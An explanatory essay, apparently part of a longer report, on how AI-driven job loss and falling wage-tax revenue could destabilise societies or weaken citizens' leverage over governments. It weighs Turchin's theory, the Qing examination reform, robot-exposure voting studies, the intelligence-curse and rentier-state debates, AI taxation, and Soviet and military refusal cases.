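AI could affect all three by holding down wages, closing off careers for graduates, and reducing the taxes that governments collect from people's work. If Turchin is right to multiply the three, moderate changes in each could be dangerous in combination. Multiplying makes some sense, since angry workers and ambitious leaders may each achieve little without the other. But it is an assumption, and an index of 3.4 does not mean that a revolution is 3.4 times as likely.

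The measures are also open to criticism. No official statistic counts the elite, so Turchin has used substitutes such as the number of lawyers, the number of very rich households and the cost of a year at Yale compared with a worker's wage. These need not move together, and a researcher who can choose among them has a better chance of finding the expected pattern. The index also includes distrust of the government, which is part of what it is supposed to explain. If people lose trust during a crisis, the index rises without having predicted the crisis.

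Turchin's reputation rests largely on a forecast he published in *Nature* in 2010 that political instability in the United States and Western Europe would grow over the next decade. Instability did grow, and in 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported that anti-government demonstrations and riots had become more frequent in the United States and several European countries. The attack on the US Capitol followed in early 2021.

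Turchin's forecast was a real success, because he made it publicly and in advance. But it was one forecast of a general direction, made soon after a financial crisis, and the model did not include the pandemic or the police killing of George Floyd, which set off the largest American protests of 2020. Turchin also proposed that American political violence peaks about every 50 years. He found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, but not around 1820, when the pattern would also predict one. Three peaks are too few to establish a cycle, and the model did not predict whether institutions would survive the unrest. American courts kept working, and Congress confirmed the election result within a day of the attack on the Capitol.

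In a 2023 essay, Turchin argued that AI threatens stability more than earlier machines did because it can replace people with advanced degrees, particularly lawyers. He has pointed out elsewhere that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, as were Lincoln and Gandhi. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal applies his theory to artificial general intelligence and warns that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the whole United States.

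Frustrated graduates may work through institutions instead of attacking them. Turchin's *Elite Dynamics and Inequality* links Zohran Mamdani's victory in New York's 2025 mayoral election to educated people angry that they could not join the elite. If he is right, they organised and won an election, which is how a democracy is supposed to absorb such pressure.

### China's civil service examination

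One way to test Turchin's theory is to compare places where many people lost a career with places where few did. This is more informative than naming educated revolutionary leaders, because any revolution has some. China allows such a comparison because in 1905 the Qing dynasty abolished the examination that China had used to select officials for over 1,300 years. Candidates studied for years, and passing brought status as well as a chance of office. The reform was meant to modernise education, but it made much of their preparation worthless.

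The government had set a quota for the entry-level examination in each prefecture. A higher quota relative to the population meant that more people could hope to rise. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used these quotas to measure how many would-be officials lost their route upwards. They found that, across 262 prefectures, those with higher quotas per person were more likely to produce revolutionaries after the exams were abolished and had more uprisings in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended the empire.

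Prefectures with high quotas might have differed in other ways, such as being richer. To check this, Bai and Jia used two influences on the quotas that should not themselves have caused a revolution: the number of small rivers, and how well a prefecture had done in the examinations for a short period before the quotas existed. Their result still held. They also found that people who had studied in Japan contributed to the revolution, so modern education did not simply pacify those who could no longer advance through the examinations.

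Some of the unrest may have had a different cause. *The Making of Bad Gentry* argues that the hope of promotion had kept local elites honest when they collected taxes. After the examination was abolished, they had less reason to behave well, and ordinary people protested against them. If so, blocked careers damaged local government directly, whether or not the disappointed candidates rebelled.

Bai and Jia's comparison is the best evidence that blocked careers can contribute to a revolution. It explains why some prefectures were more rebellious than others, but it does not show that blocked careers brought down the dynasty. The Qing had also lost a war with Japan, owed huge sums to foreign powers, and angered provincial elites by nationalising railways in 1911. A stronger state might have survived even with as many disappointed candidates. The revolution began with a soldiers' mutiny in Wuchang.

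The precedent fits AI in one respect. Someone who has spent years training as a lawyer or programmer cannot easily start again, just as the candidates could not recover the years they had spent on the classics. But the Qing court closed the route for everyone at once, so the candidates knew whom to blame. If AI closes careers, it will probably do so through thousands of separate hiring decisions over several years.

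### Industrial robots and the radical right

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines how automation affected voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

The researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, rather than using their current job. A man who lost his factory job to a robot might now be a security guard, and his current job would wrongly suggest that robots had not affected him. The researchers then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

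More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right. Support was 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. Average support was only about 5%, so this is roughly the difference between 3% and 7%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

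The exposure estimate depends on people's skills and where they live, which can also affect their vote for reasons unrelated to robots. The result remained after adjustment for opposition to immigration, traditional values and other known causes of radical-right support, which makes those other reasons a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

Votes for the radical right can lead to institutional failure if the party wins and then weakens the courts or the press, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary after 2010. The votes alone are not an institutional failure, and the robot study does not show that one followed. It does show that economic grievance can affect politics even when few voters are demanding action on robots. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which workers blamed their insecurity on trade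 and immigration more than on machines.

### Attitudes to AI and work

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not been shown a political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

This expectation may reduce trust in democracy. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs examined survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and ran experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* (2026) reports that people who read about a future in which AI replaced workers expressed less trust in democratic institutions, and were less willing to take part in politics concerning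 AI, than people who read that it created jobs.

Distrust adds to the grievance, but people who withdraw from politics are harder to organise. Battiston and colleagues found a similar reluctance to act. About 43% of all their participants said they would sign a petition on automation and AI, but only around 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced political statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. The researchers suggest this helps explain why parties have said so little about AI. Without organised demand, a government may do nothing until the problem is much bigger.

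Studies of voting disagree about which parties benefit when workers are exposed to AI. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* finds more support for the radical right among exposed workers in 26 European countries, apparently because they wrongly blame migration and lose trust in politics. But its interviews ended before ChatGPT's release. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that exposed workers in Western Europe are less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right. He argues that many of them expect AI to raise their pay. If so, their politics could change quickly once they expected AI to hurt them.

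In the United States, Antoniades and colleagues found that strong demand for AI workers raised a county's Democratic vote between 2020 and 2024. They think moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a good local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The estimated effect is surprisingly large: an increase of about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that were for AI jobs raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. AI hiring may partly reflect other advantages of prosperous places, although the researchers adjusted for several. The study measured the effect of gaining AI jobs, and voters in places that lose work may react very differently.

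Those places may not be the old industrial towns. Brookings (2026) reports that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, because of the kinds of jobs people do there. Graduates can also take part in the kind of backlash that followed the adoption of robots. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* links feeling threatened by technology to support for right-wing populist parties among graduates.

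It is also unclear whom people would blame. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI would replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. They were keener than AI's supporters to tax and regulate AI, but also to reduce immigration. They were also more likely than AI's supporters to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. Politicians on the left or the right could therefore try to win them over.

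Compensation might not be enough to calm people who lose their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. One in five workers said they would rather keep their job than receive a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs also cites research suggesting that welfare payments did little to prevent the political backlash against earlier automation. These findings weaken Voth's case for welfare, though people may answer the survey differently once they have lost a job and need the money.

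Jacobs found no clear relationship between people's fear for their own jobs and their support for right-wing or populist parties. In Britain, however, people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". The survey cannot show which belief came first, but it suggests that researchers who ask only about personal risk could miss some of the grievance.

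### Has AI taken enough work to cause unrest?

By late 2026, fear of job loss had spread much further than job loss itself. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, though the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month.

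The count could be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, while others may replace people with AI and not mention it. The count also leaves out people whom firms never hired, and the fall in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations may be more important than the layoffs. AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest, although few laid-off marketing staff will move into that work.

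A serious problem would be slow to show up in the national unemployment rate. Suppose 5% of workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and their unemployment rate rises from 4% to 14%. The national rate would rise by only half a percentage point. People who give up looking for work or take a worse job do not count as unemployed.

To show that AI had reduced workers' income or status on a large scale, researchers would need to compare workers in exposed occupations with similar workers in other occupations over time. Employment or pay would have to be lower among the exposed workers for at least a couple of years, by more than interest rates or a slump in their industry could explain. If most of those who lost their jobs soon found similar work at similar pay, there would be much less reason to expect unrest. For graduates, strong evidence would be a growing share in jobs that do not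 need a degree, particularly among those who had studied for the most exposed professions.

The Swing riots suggest looking for unrest first in places where exposed jobs are concentrated and other work is scarce, such as a town that depends on call centres. AI could also be harder to absorb than the threshing machine. Some farm labourers could find work by moving to a factory town, but an office worker whose job disappears has fewer places to go if AI is taking over similar work in every other office at the same time.

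## Governments that no longer depend on taxes from workers

If AI took over a large share of work, governments would lose tax revenue from wages. They might replace it by taxing the companies that profit from AI. Some authors fear that a government funded this way would have less reason to serve its citizens, even if it had plenty of money and faced no unrest.

### The general argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

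Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them works without people. A government needs people to earn taxable incomes and staff its offices, so it weakens itself if it lets them starve or drives them abroad. No law provides this protection, and it is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

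If AI did the work instead, this protection would disappear, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate influence to weaken too. A strike achieves little if the factory can run without the strikers. People could still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them or restricting their rights. This could happen without an AI that seeks power, because companies and governments each have a reason to replace human workers if keeping them means falling behind competitors.

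In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in how society develops. In the worse one, people struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, partly because changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other.

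Those in power have often mistreated people whose labour they needed. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and migrants do most of the work in Qatar but have few political rights. Dependence gives workers power only if they can leave or refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have committed atrocities while relying on human labour. They argue that this reliance still limited how badly people could be treated, because a system that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

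### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that most governments gain when people are healthy, skilled and inventive, because much of their revenue comes from citizens' work. If AI produced most of the economy's output, governments would depend more on AI companies' profits and less on citizens. The researchers compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics.

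Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison in 2025 as the "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. In their view, powerful organisations look after people mainly for the financial return. Technology companies offer programmers high salaries and free meals because they need their work, and governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI can do the same work more cheaply, this return disappears.

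Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, but AI might replace them too. Competition between countries could make the curse worse, because a state that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might fall behind one that did not.

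### What a government gains from schooling

An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose it costs a government 10,000 to educate a child, and the schooling raises the child's lifetime wages by 50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back 15,000. If AI cuts the wage gain to 20,000, the government gets back only 6,000. The example ignores inflation and the long delay before the government collects the tax.

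| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of schooling | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rise in lifetime wages | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra tax at 30% | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Government's gain or loss | +5,000 | −4,000 |
| Pupil's gain after tax | 35,000 | 14,000 |
| Total gain | 40,000 | 10,000 |

At a tax rate of 30%, a government recovers the 10,000 cost of schooling a pupil only if the pupil's wages rise by at least about 33,300. With a rise of only 20,000, the pupil and the government together would still be 10,000 better off, but a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding the schooling. AI could also restore the revenue motive. If AI tutors halved the cost to 5,000, the government would gain 1,000 even with the smaller wage rise. If AI made educated workers more productive instead of replacing them, the government would gain more than before.

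Governments also have reasons to help people who will never repay the cost. Retired people are the clearest case. OECD countries spend about 8% of their economic output on public pensions, although most recipients will never work again. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians who cut pensions tend to lose support. In the United States, the poorer half of taxpayers pay only about 3% of federal income tax, but their children can still attend public schools.

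Governments have also expanded schooling because they feared revolt. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that undemocratic governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars because they hoped schools would teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work to show that states educate their people because they depend on them. But these rulers wanted peace more than revenue, and they may not have offered the education people would have chosen.

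Governments also spend some money because voters and officials think it is right. For example, American law has required public schools to educate disabled children since 1975, including children who will probably never earn enough to repay the cost in tax.

The revenue motive is therefore only one of several, and its loss need not end public schooling. The other motives might not last, however. Votes protect people only while rulers respect elections, and if rulers conceded voting rights mainly to get tax revenue, those rights might not be safe once rulers no longer need it. Fear of revolt restrains rulers only while a revolt could succeed, and Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless.

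### Did rulers give people a voice in return for taxes?

English history offers some support for the idea of such a bargain. Medieval kings summoned parliaments largely to get consent to taxes, often for wars. Charles I ruled without Parliament for 11 years but had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for resources made states more responsive, and on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who stressed that governments rely on people to pay willingly. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers had most reason to bargain with people who could move or hide their wealth, such as merchants.

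These bargains gave landowners and merchants, but not ordinary workers, a say in government. English farm labourers paid taxes on goods such as beer for generations before most of them could vote. Rulers in France, Prussia and Russia also collected heavy taxes for long periods without sharing much power.

The order of events also weakens the claim that workers got the vote because governments needed tax from their wages. Most white American men had been able to vote for about a century before the number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. Other pressures, such as fear of revolution, probably did more to extend the vote to workers. This is mildly reassuring, because people who gained the vote for other reasons need not lose it when they pay less tax.

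More recent data support a narrower version of the bargain. In a 2004 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross reported that governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes rose relative to people's incomes. People apparently object more to paying for bad services than to taxation itself. If so, a government that used AI profits to provide good services at little cost to citizens would face less pressure to share power.

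The best evidence that taxes make people demand a voice in government comes from a field experiment by the economist Jonathan Weigel in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hardly anyone there had paid property tax before 2016. Weigel randomly assigned a door-to-door tax campaign to some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, even though taking part cost them roughly a day's household income.

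Random assignment makes it unlikely that the neighbourhoods differed in other important ways. But the campaign was also most residents' first real contact with the state, and it led them to see the provincial government as more capable. They may have taken part because they thought the government could now do something for them, rather than because they resented the tax. The experiment measured whether people demanded a voice, but did not measure whether the government gave them one. It also does not show that people who have voted and protested all their lives would stop if their taxes fell.

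### Does oil prevent democracy?

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when governments do not need their people's taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross found that, among 113 countries, those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income and region. He suggested three reasons. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and an oil economy may not produce the educated and specialised workers who tend to demand political rights.

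Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries that depend on oil differ from others in lasting ways that are hard to measure. For example, a badly run autocracy may look dependent on oil because the rest of its economy is weak. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its reliance on resources grew. They found no such pattern, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

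Haber and Menaldo had assumed that the effect of oil stayed the same for two centuries. In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and agreed that oil might have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 it had made autocracies markedly less likely to become democratic. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a larger share, just as prices rose sharply.

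Andersen and Ross's explanation is plausible because a government cannot fund itself with oil money it does not receive. But the period since 1980 is short, and many of the oil-rich autocracies are neighbours in the Middle East with much else in common. The evidence also comes mainly from autocracies that survived, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about democracies that might decline as well.

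### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Even among autocracies, oil has had very different results. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos and Teodoro Obiang came to power, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

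Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money share it when they fear an organised movement that could take over the central government. Oman faced such a movement in the 1960s and 1970s, when Marxists who wanted to overthrow the Gulf's monarchies came to lead a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. Sultan Qaboos, who had deposed his father in 1970, spent oil money on schools and clinics to win people over. Rulers without oil may be just as afraid but cannot afford such spending. Separatist movements do not have the same effect, because better public services rarely satisfy them and governments usually respond with force.

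To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared oil-rich countries that faced such a threat with those that did not. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to education and healthcare was more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Rebellions do not happen at random, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap.

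Oman shows that a government can look after people without needing their taxes, but Omanis gained schools without gaining much political power. Qaboos ruled until his death in 2020, and political parties remained illegal. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would last, because rulers could return to repression once the threat had passed. Eibl and Hertog expect it to last longer, since cutting an established welfare programme gives opponents a cause to rally around. Oman's welfare state outlived the Dhofar rebellion by decades, which fits their view.

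Norway has remained a democracy since it found large oil reserves in 1969. It already had a stable democratic government and an honest civil service, and the state put much of the oil money into a fund now worth around $2 trillion. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti reported a similar pattern across countries in 2019. They compared countries that discovered oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the countries that discovered oil became less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already fairly democratic largely avoided this decline.

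This is only partly reassuring. Venezuela had been a democracy for 40 years when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and he and his successor dismantled it while oil paid for much of the state. Norway never stopped taxing wages. It saved much of its oil income in a fund and normally spends only about 3% of the fund each year, so its government continued to depend on workers. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but not what a democracy would do if its citizens had hardly any taxable income.

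### How AI profits differ from oil

AI profits are harder to tax than oil because companies can move them abroad more easily. An oil field stays under the control of the government whose territory it is in, but a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use it. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they accepted an arrangement that exempts multinationals based in the United States from the main parts of that tax. Governments could tax data centres more easily, because these are harder to move once companies have built them.

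The companies that profit most from AI are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. If AI replaced workers in Kenya or Portugal, the government there could lose income tax and gain little from AI companies. Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that such a government would not become a rentier state, just as oil-producing countries did not while foreign companies kept the profits. It would have less revenue, which would threaten its capacity, and it might need its remaining taxpayers more than before.

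AI companies may also make less taxable profit than Drago and Laine expect. If several companies sell equally good AI models, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them. The benefits would then go to customers through cheaper services, or to the owners of scarce things such as land and electricity. Governments could still tax those gains, but they would have to collect the tax from many people and businesses instead of a handful of AI companies.

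Taxing AI profits also takes more skill than taxing oil. A weak government can station guards at a port and charge for each barrel. To tax a multinational software company, it needs accountants who can work out what one subsidiary should have charged another. A state that can do this already has some of the capacity that many resource-rich countries lacked when they found oil. However, a skilled tax agency can serve an autocrat as well as a democracy. And if most revenue came from ten companies instead of millions of workers, the government would need far fewer people to cooperate.

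### Taxing an economy with little human work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, examine how governments could raise money as AI replaces workers. A wage tax raises a share of national income equal to the tax rate multiplied by workers' share of that income. A 30% tax raises 15% of national income if workers receive half of it, but only 6% if they receive a fifth. Raising the rate can only help up to a point, because even a 100% tax cannot collect more than workers earn. But if AI doubled the size of the economy while workers' share halved, the same tax rate would raise as much money as before.

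Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, for as long as people still do most of the consuming. These taxes apply to spending whether the money comes from wages or investments. Governments could also tax AI services this way when consumers buy them, which would raise some money even in countries without AI companies. But if most people lived on state payments, a tax on their spending would largely take back money the government had paid out.

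Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest nearly everything and little reaches consumers. For this stage, they propose taxing AI capital itself, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate depends only on how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and comes to about 4%. At that rate, capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would still grow by about 15%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%.

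Governments could also tax rents, meaning profits beyond what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. In principle, this raises money without discouraging investment, but it is hard to distinguish a rent from a fair reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Existing corporate taxes may collect little while companies are investing heavily, because companies can deduct much of the cost. US federal revenue from corporate income tax fell by about 15% in fiscal year 2025, during the data-centre boom, partly because Congress had let companies deduct investments sooner.

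These proposals show that a government could support people without taxing their work. But Korinek and Lockwood assume in their calculations that the government would want to, which Drago and Laine doubt. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people came to depend on state payments, the government would gain economic power over them.

Korinek and Lockwood's idea of spreading ownership of AI companies widely may do more to address that worry. Shareholders' income does not depend on the government's annual budget, although a government could still tax or seize it. Such a scheme would have to begin while ordinary people still had enough political influence to demand it.

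### How much governments still depend on workers

American workers' share of income is at a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 with a share below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the same quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947. This figure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

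Most of the decline in workers' share happened before generative AI. The share was 66.2% on the Bureau's measure at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Kulveit and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, wrote that the American share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at about 52% in 2024, less than two percentage points lower than 20 years earlier.

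The latest fall in American workers' share of output came as total hours worked rose slightly, by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the same period, but hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. AI may have contributed to the extra output, but these figures cannot show how much. So far, workers are still needed, but they are getting a smaller share of what they help to produce.

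Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In fiscal year 2025, about 51% of US federal revenue came from individual income tax and 33% from payroll taxes, compared with 9% from corporate income tax. Some of the individual income tax was on income from investments rather than work. Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, taxes on goods and services almost a third, and corporate tax about 12%.

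Saudi Arabia got about 60% of its revenue from oil in 2024. To reach that share of US federal revenue, corporate tax would have to bring in about 16 times as much as in 2025, if other revenue stayed the same. To reach 30%, roughly the share that Drago and Laine give for oil in Norway, it would have to bring in four or five times as much. A collapse in wages would raise corporate tax's share faster, but nothing like that had happened by late 2026.

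These totals could hide a growing dependence on fewer people. The richest 1% of American taxpayers already pay about 40% of federal income tax. Stock that AI companies give their staff also counts as pay, so workers' share of income could hold steady while most workers fell behind. The evidence for the intelligence curse would be stronger if governments that came to rely on revenue from AI profits then cut spending on schools and health, while similar governments that still relied on taxing wages did not.

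## Governments that no longer depend on human soldiers and officials

Rulers need people's obedience as well as their taxes. A president who wants to clear protesters from a square needs a general to pass on the order, drivers to move the troops and soldiers willing to use force. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or leak the plan. Some authors fear that rulers would escape this limit if AI did these jobs. But staff who can disobey can also wreck an institution, as many did in the Soviet Union, so replacing them could reduce the risk of collapse while making the state easier to misuse.

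### How refusal limits rulers

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his troops in battle.

A few refusals are often not enough to stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and lost their posts, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still contributed to a public outcry that forced the president to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

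The ability to disobey orders protects the public only if the people who have it use it well. A month before Nixon's order, Chile's commanders used their control of the armed forces to overthrow an elected president.

### A bank run on the Soviet state

The Soviet Union is a well-known case of a state whose staff stopped obeying it. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Communist Party controlled the government, the economy and most organised social life. By the end of 1991, the party had lost power and the country had split into 15 states.

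The political scientist Steven Solnick, in *Stealing the State* (1998), compared the Soviet collapse to a bank run. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money even from a sound bank if they expect others to do so, because the bank cannot pay everyone at once. Soviet officials had long had some freedom in how they ran factories, offices and local branches. Once Gorbachev's reforms loosened control from above, officials began to take the assets they were supposed to manage. Other officials took each unpunished theft as a sign that the centre was weak and that they might end up with nothing if they stayed loyal.

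A hypothetical example shows why this can happen suddenly. Suppose an official expects a career worth 100 if the organisation survives and nothing if it fails. Stealing its assets would bring 60, but being punished would mean losing 100. If the chance of punishment is 50%, stealing is worth 10 on average, so the official stays loyal if the organisation has more than a 10% chance of surviving. If the chance of punishment falls to 10%, stealing is worth 50, and the official stays loyal only if the chance of survival is above 50%. Each theft makes both survival and punishment less likely, which gives the next official more reason to steal.

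One of Solnick's main cases is the Komsomol, the party's youth league. In a report to its congress, reproduced in *The Komsomol Diagnosis* (1987), its leader Viktor Mironenko admitted that the league had grown enormously while losing influence over young people. The congress let branches manage more of their own money, at first in 56 large local organisations. By 1989 each level of the league had almost completely separate finances. The league's central office put money into banks and companies, and Mironenko insisted that any branch that broke away could claim no share of these investments. The Lithuanian and Estonian branches had closed or left by March 1991, and the league dissolved itself that September.

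China gave its local officials even more freedom, but its central hierarchies survived. Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, argued that Chinese leaders had kept their ability to monitor officials and their reputation for punishing those who broke the rules. This corresponds to keeping the chance of punishment high in the example above. Businesses with mixed public and private ownership also made outright theft less attractive.

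### Did disobedience end the Soviet Union?

Another leading explanation gives protest a much larger role. Beissinger (2009), in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, criticises accounts such as Solnick's for leaving out the millions of people who demonstrated between 1987 and 1992. In his data, protests with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as common as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. He argues that protests in one republic encouraged those in others, and that the Soviet state and communism in Eastern Europe would probably not have collapsed if the revolts had been isolated.

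Barnes (2011), in *Do We Have a Winner?*, compares these and other explanations. He agrees with Solnick that officials' seizure of assets destroyed much of the state's control over the economy, but disagrees that it broke up the country. Officials and businessmen went on stealing state assets in Russia during the 1990s, often on a larger scale, and Russia did not break up. He points out that the police, the KGB (the security service) and the army held together until the end.

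Barnes's objection is strong. The bank run explains how the central government lost control of its factories and money, but not why the country split along the borders of its republics. Protest explains more of the split, but not all of it, since the Central Asian republics became independent with little nationalist protest. Barnes also attributes the split to Gorbachev's reforms, which gave the republics elected leaders and more control over taxes, so officials who abandoned the Soviet government had another government to obey.

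Scholars also disagree about what officials did to the reforms. The historian Chris Miller thinks farm and industrial lobbies blocked the reforms until the state went bankrupt, and the economist Sergei Guriev broadly accepts this view in a review of Miller's book. Barnes thinks managers did not need to block the reforms, because they could use their new freedoms to enrich themselves.

The last refusal came in August 1991, when hardliners in the government, the KGB and the army tried to take power. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which thousands of people were defending, and the coup failed within three days. Economic managers had already weakened the Soviet state through several years of disobedience, and the refusal of armed men to obey removed the last realistic chance of holding it together by force.

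### When soldiers refuse to fire

On 11 March 1917 troops in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, killed dozens of protesters. The next morning soldiers from one of the regiments involved shot their commander and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. Tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied by that night. The tsar abdicated on 15 March, after his leading generals advised him to.

In 1989, refusals to act against protesters had different results in East Germany and China. About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, and the thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen in the city held back. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty, and local commanders had no clear order from Berlin to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders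 obeyed, and troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments or foreign occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Soldiers may change sides when they see that a government is already losing, so this finding does not show how much defections contributed to the campaigns' success.

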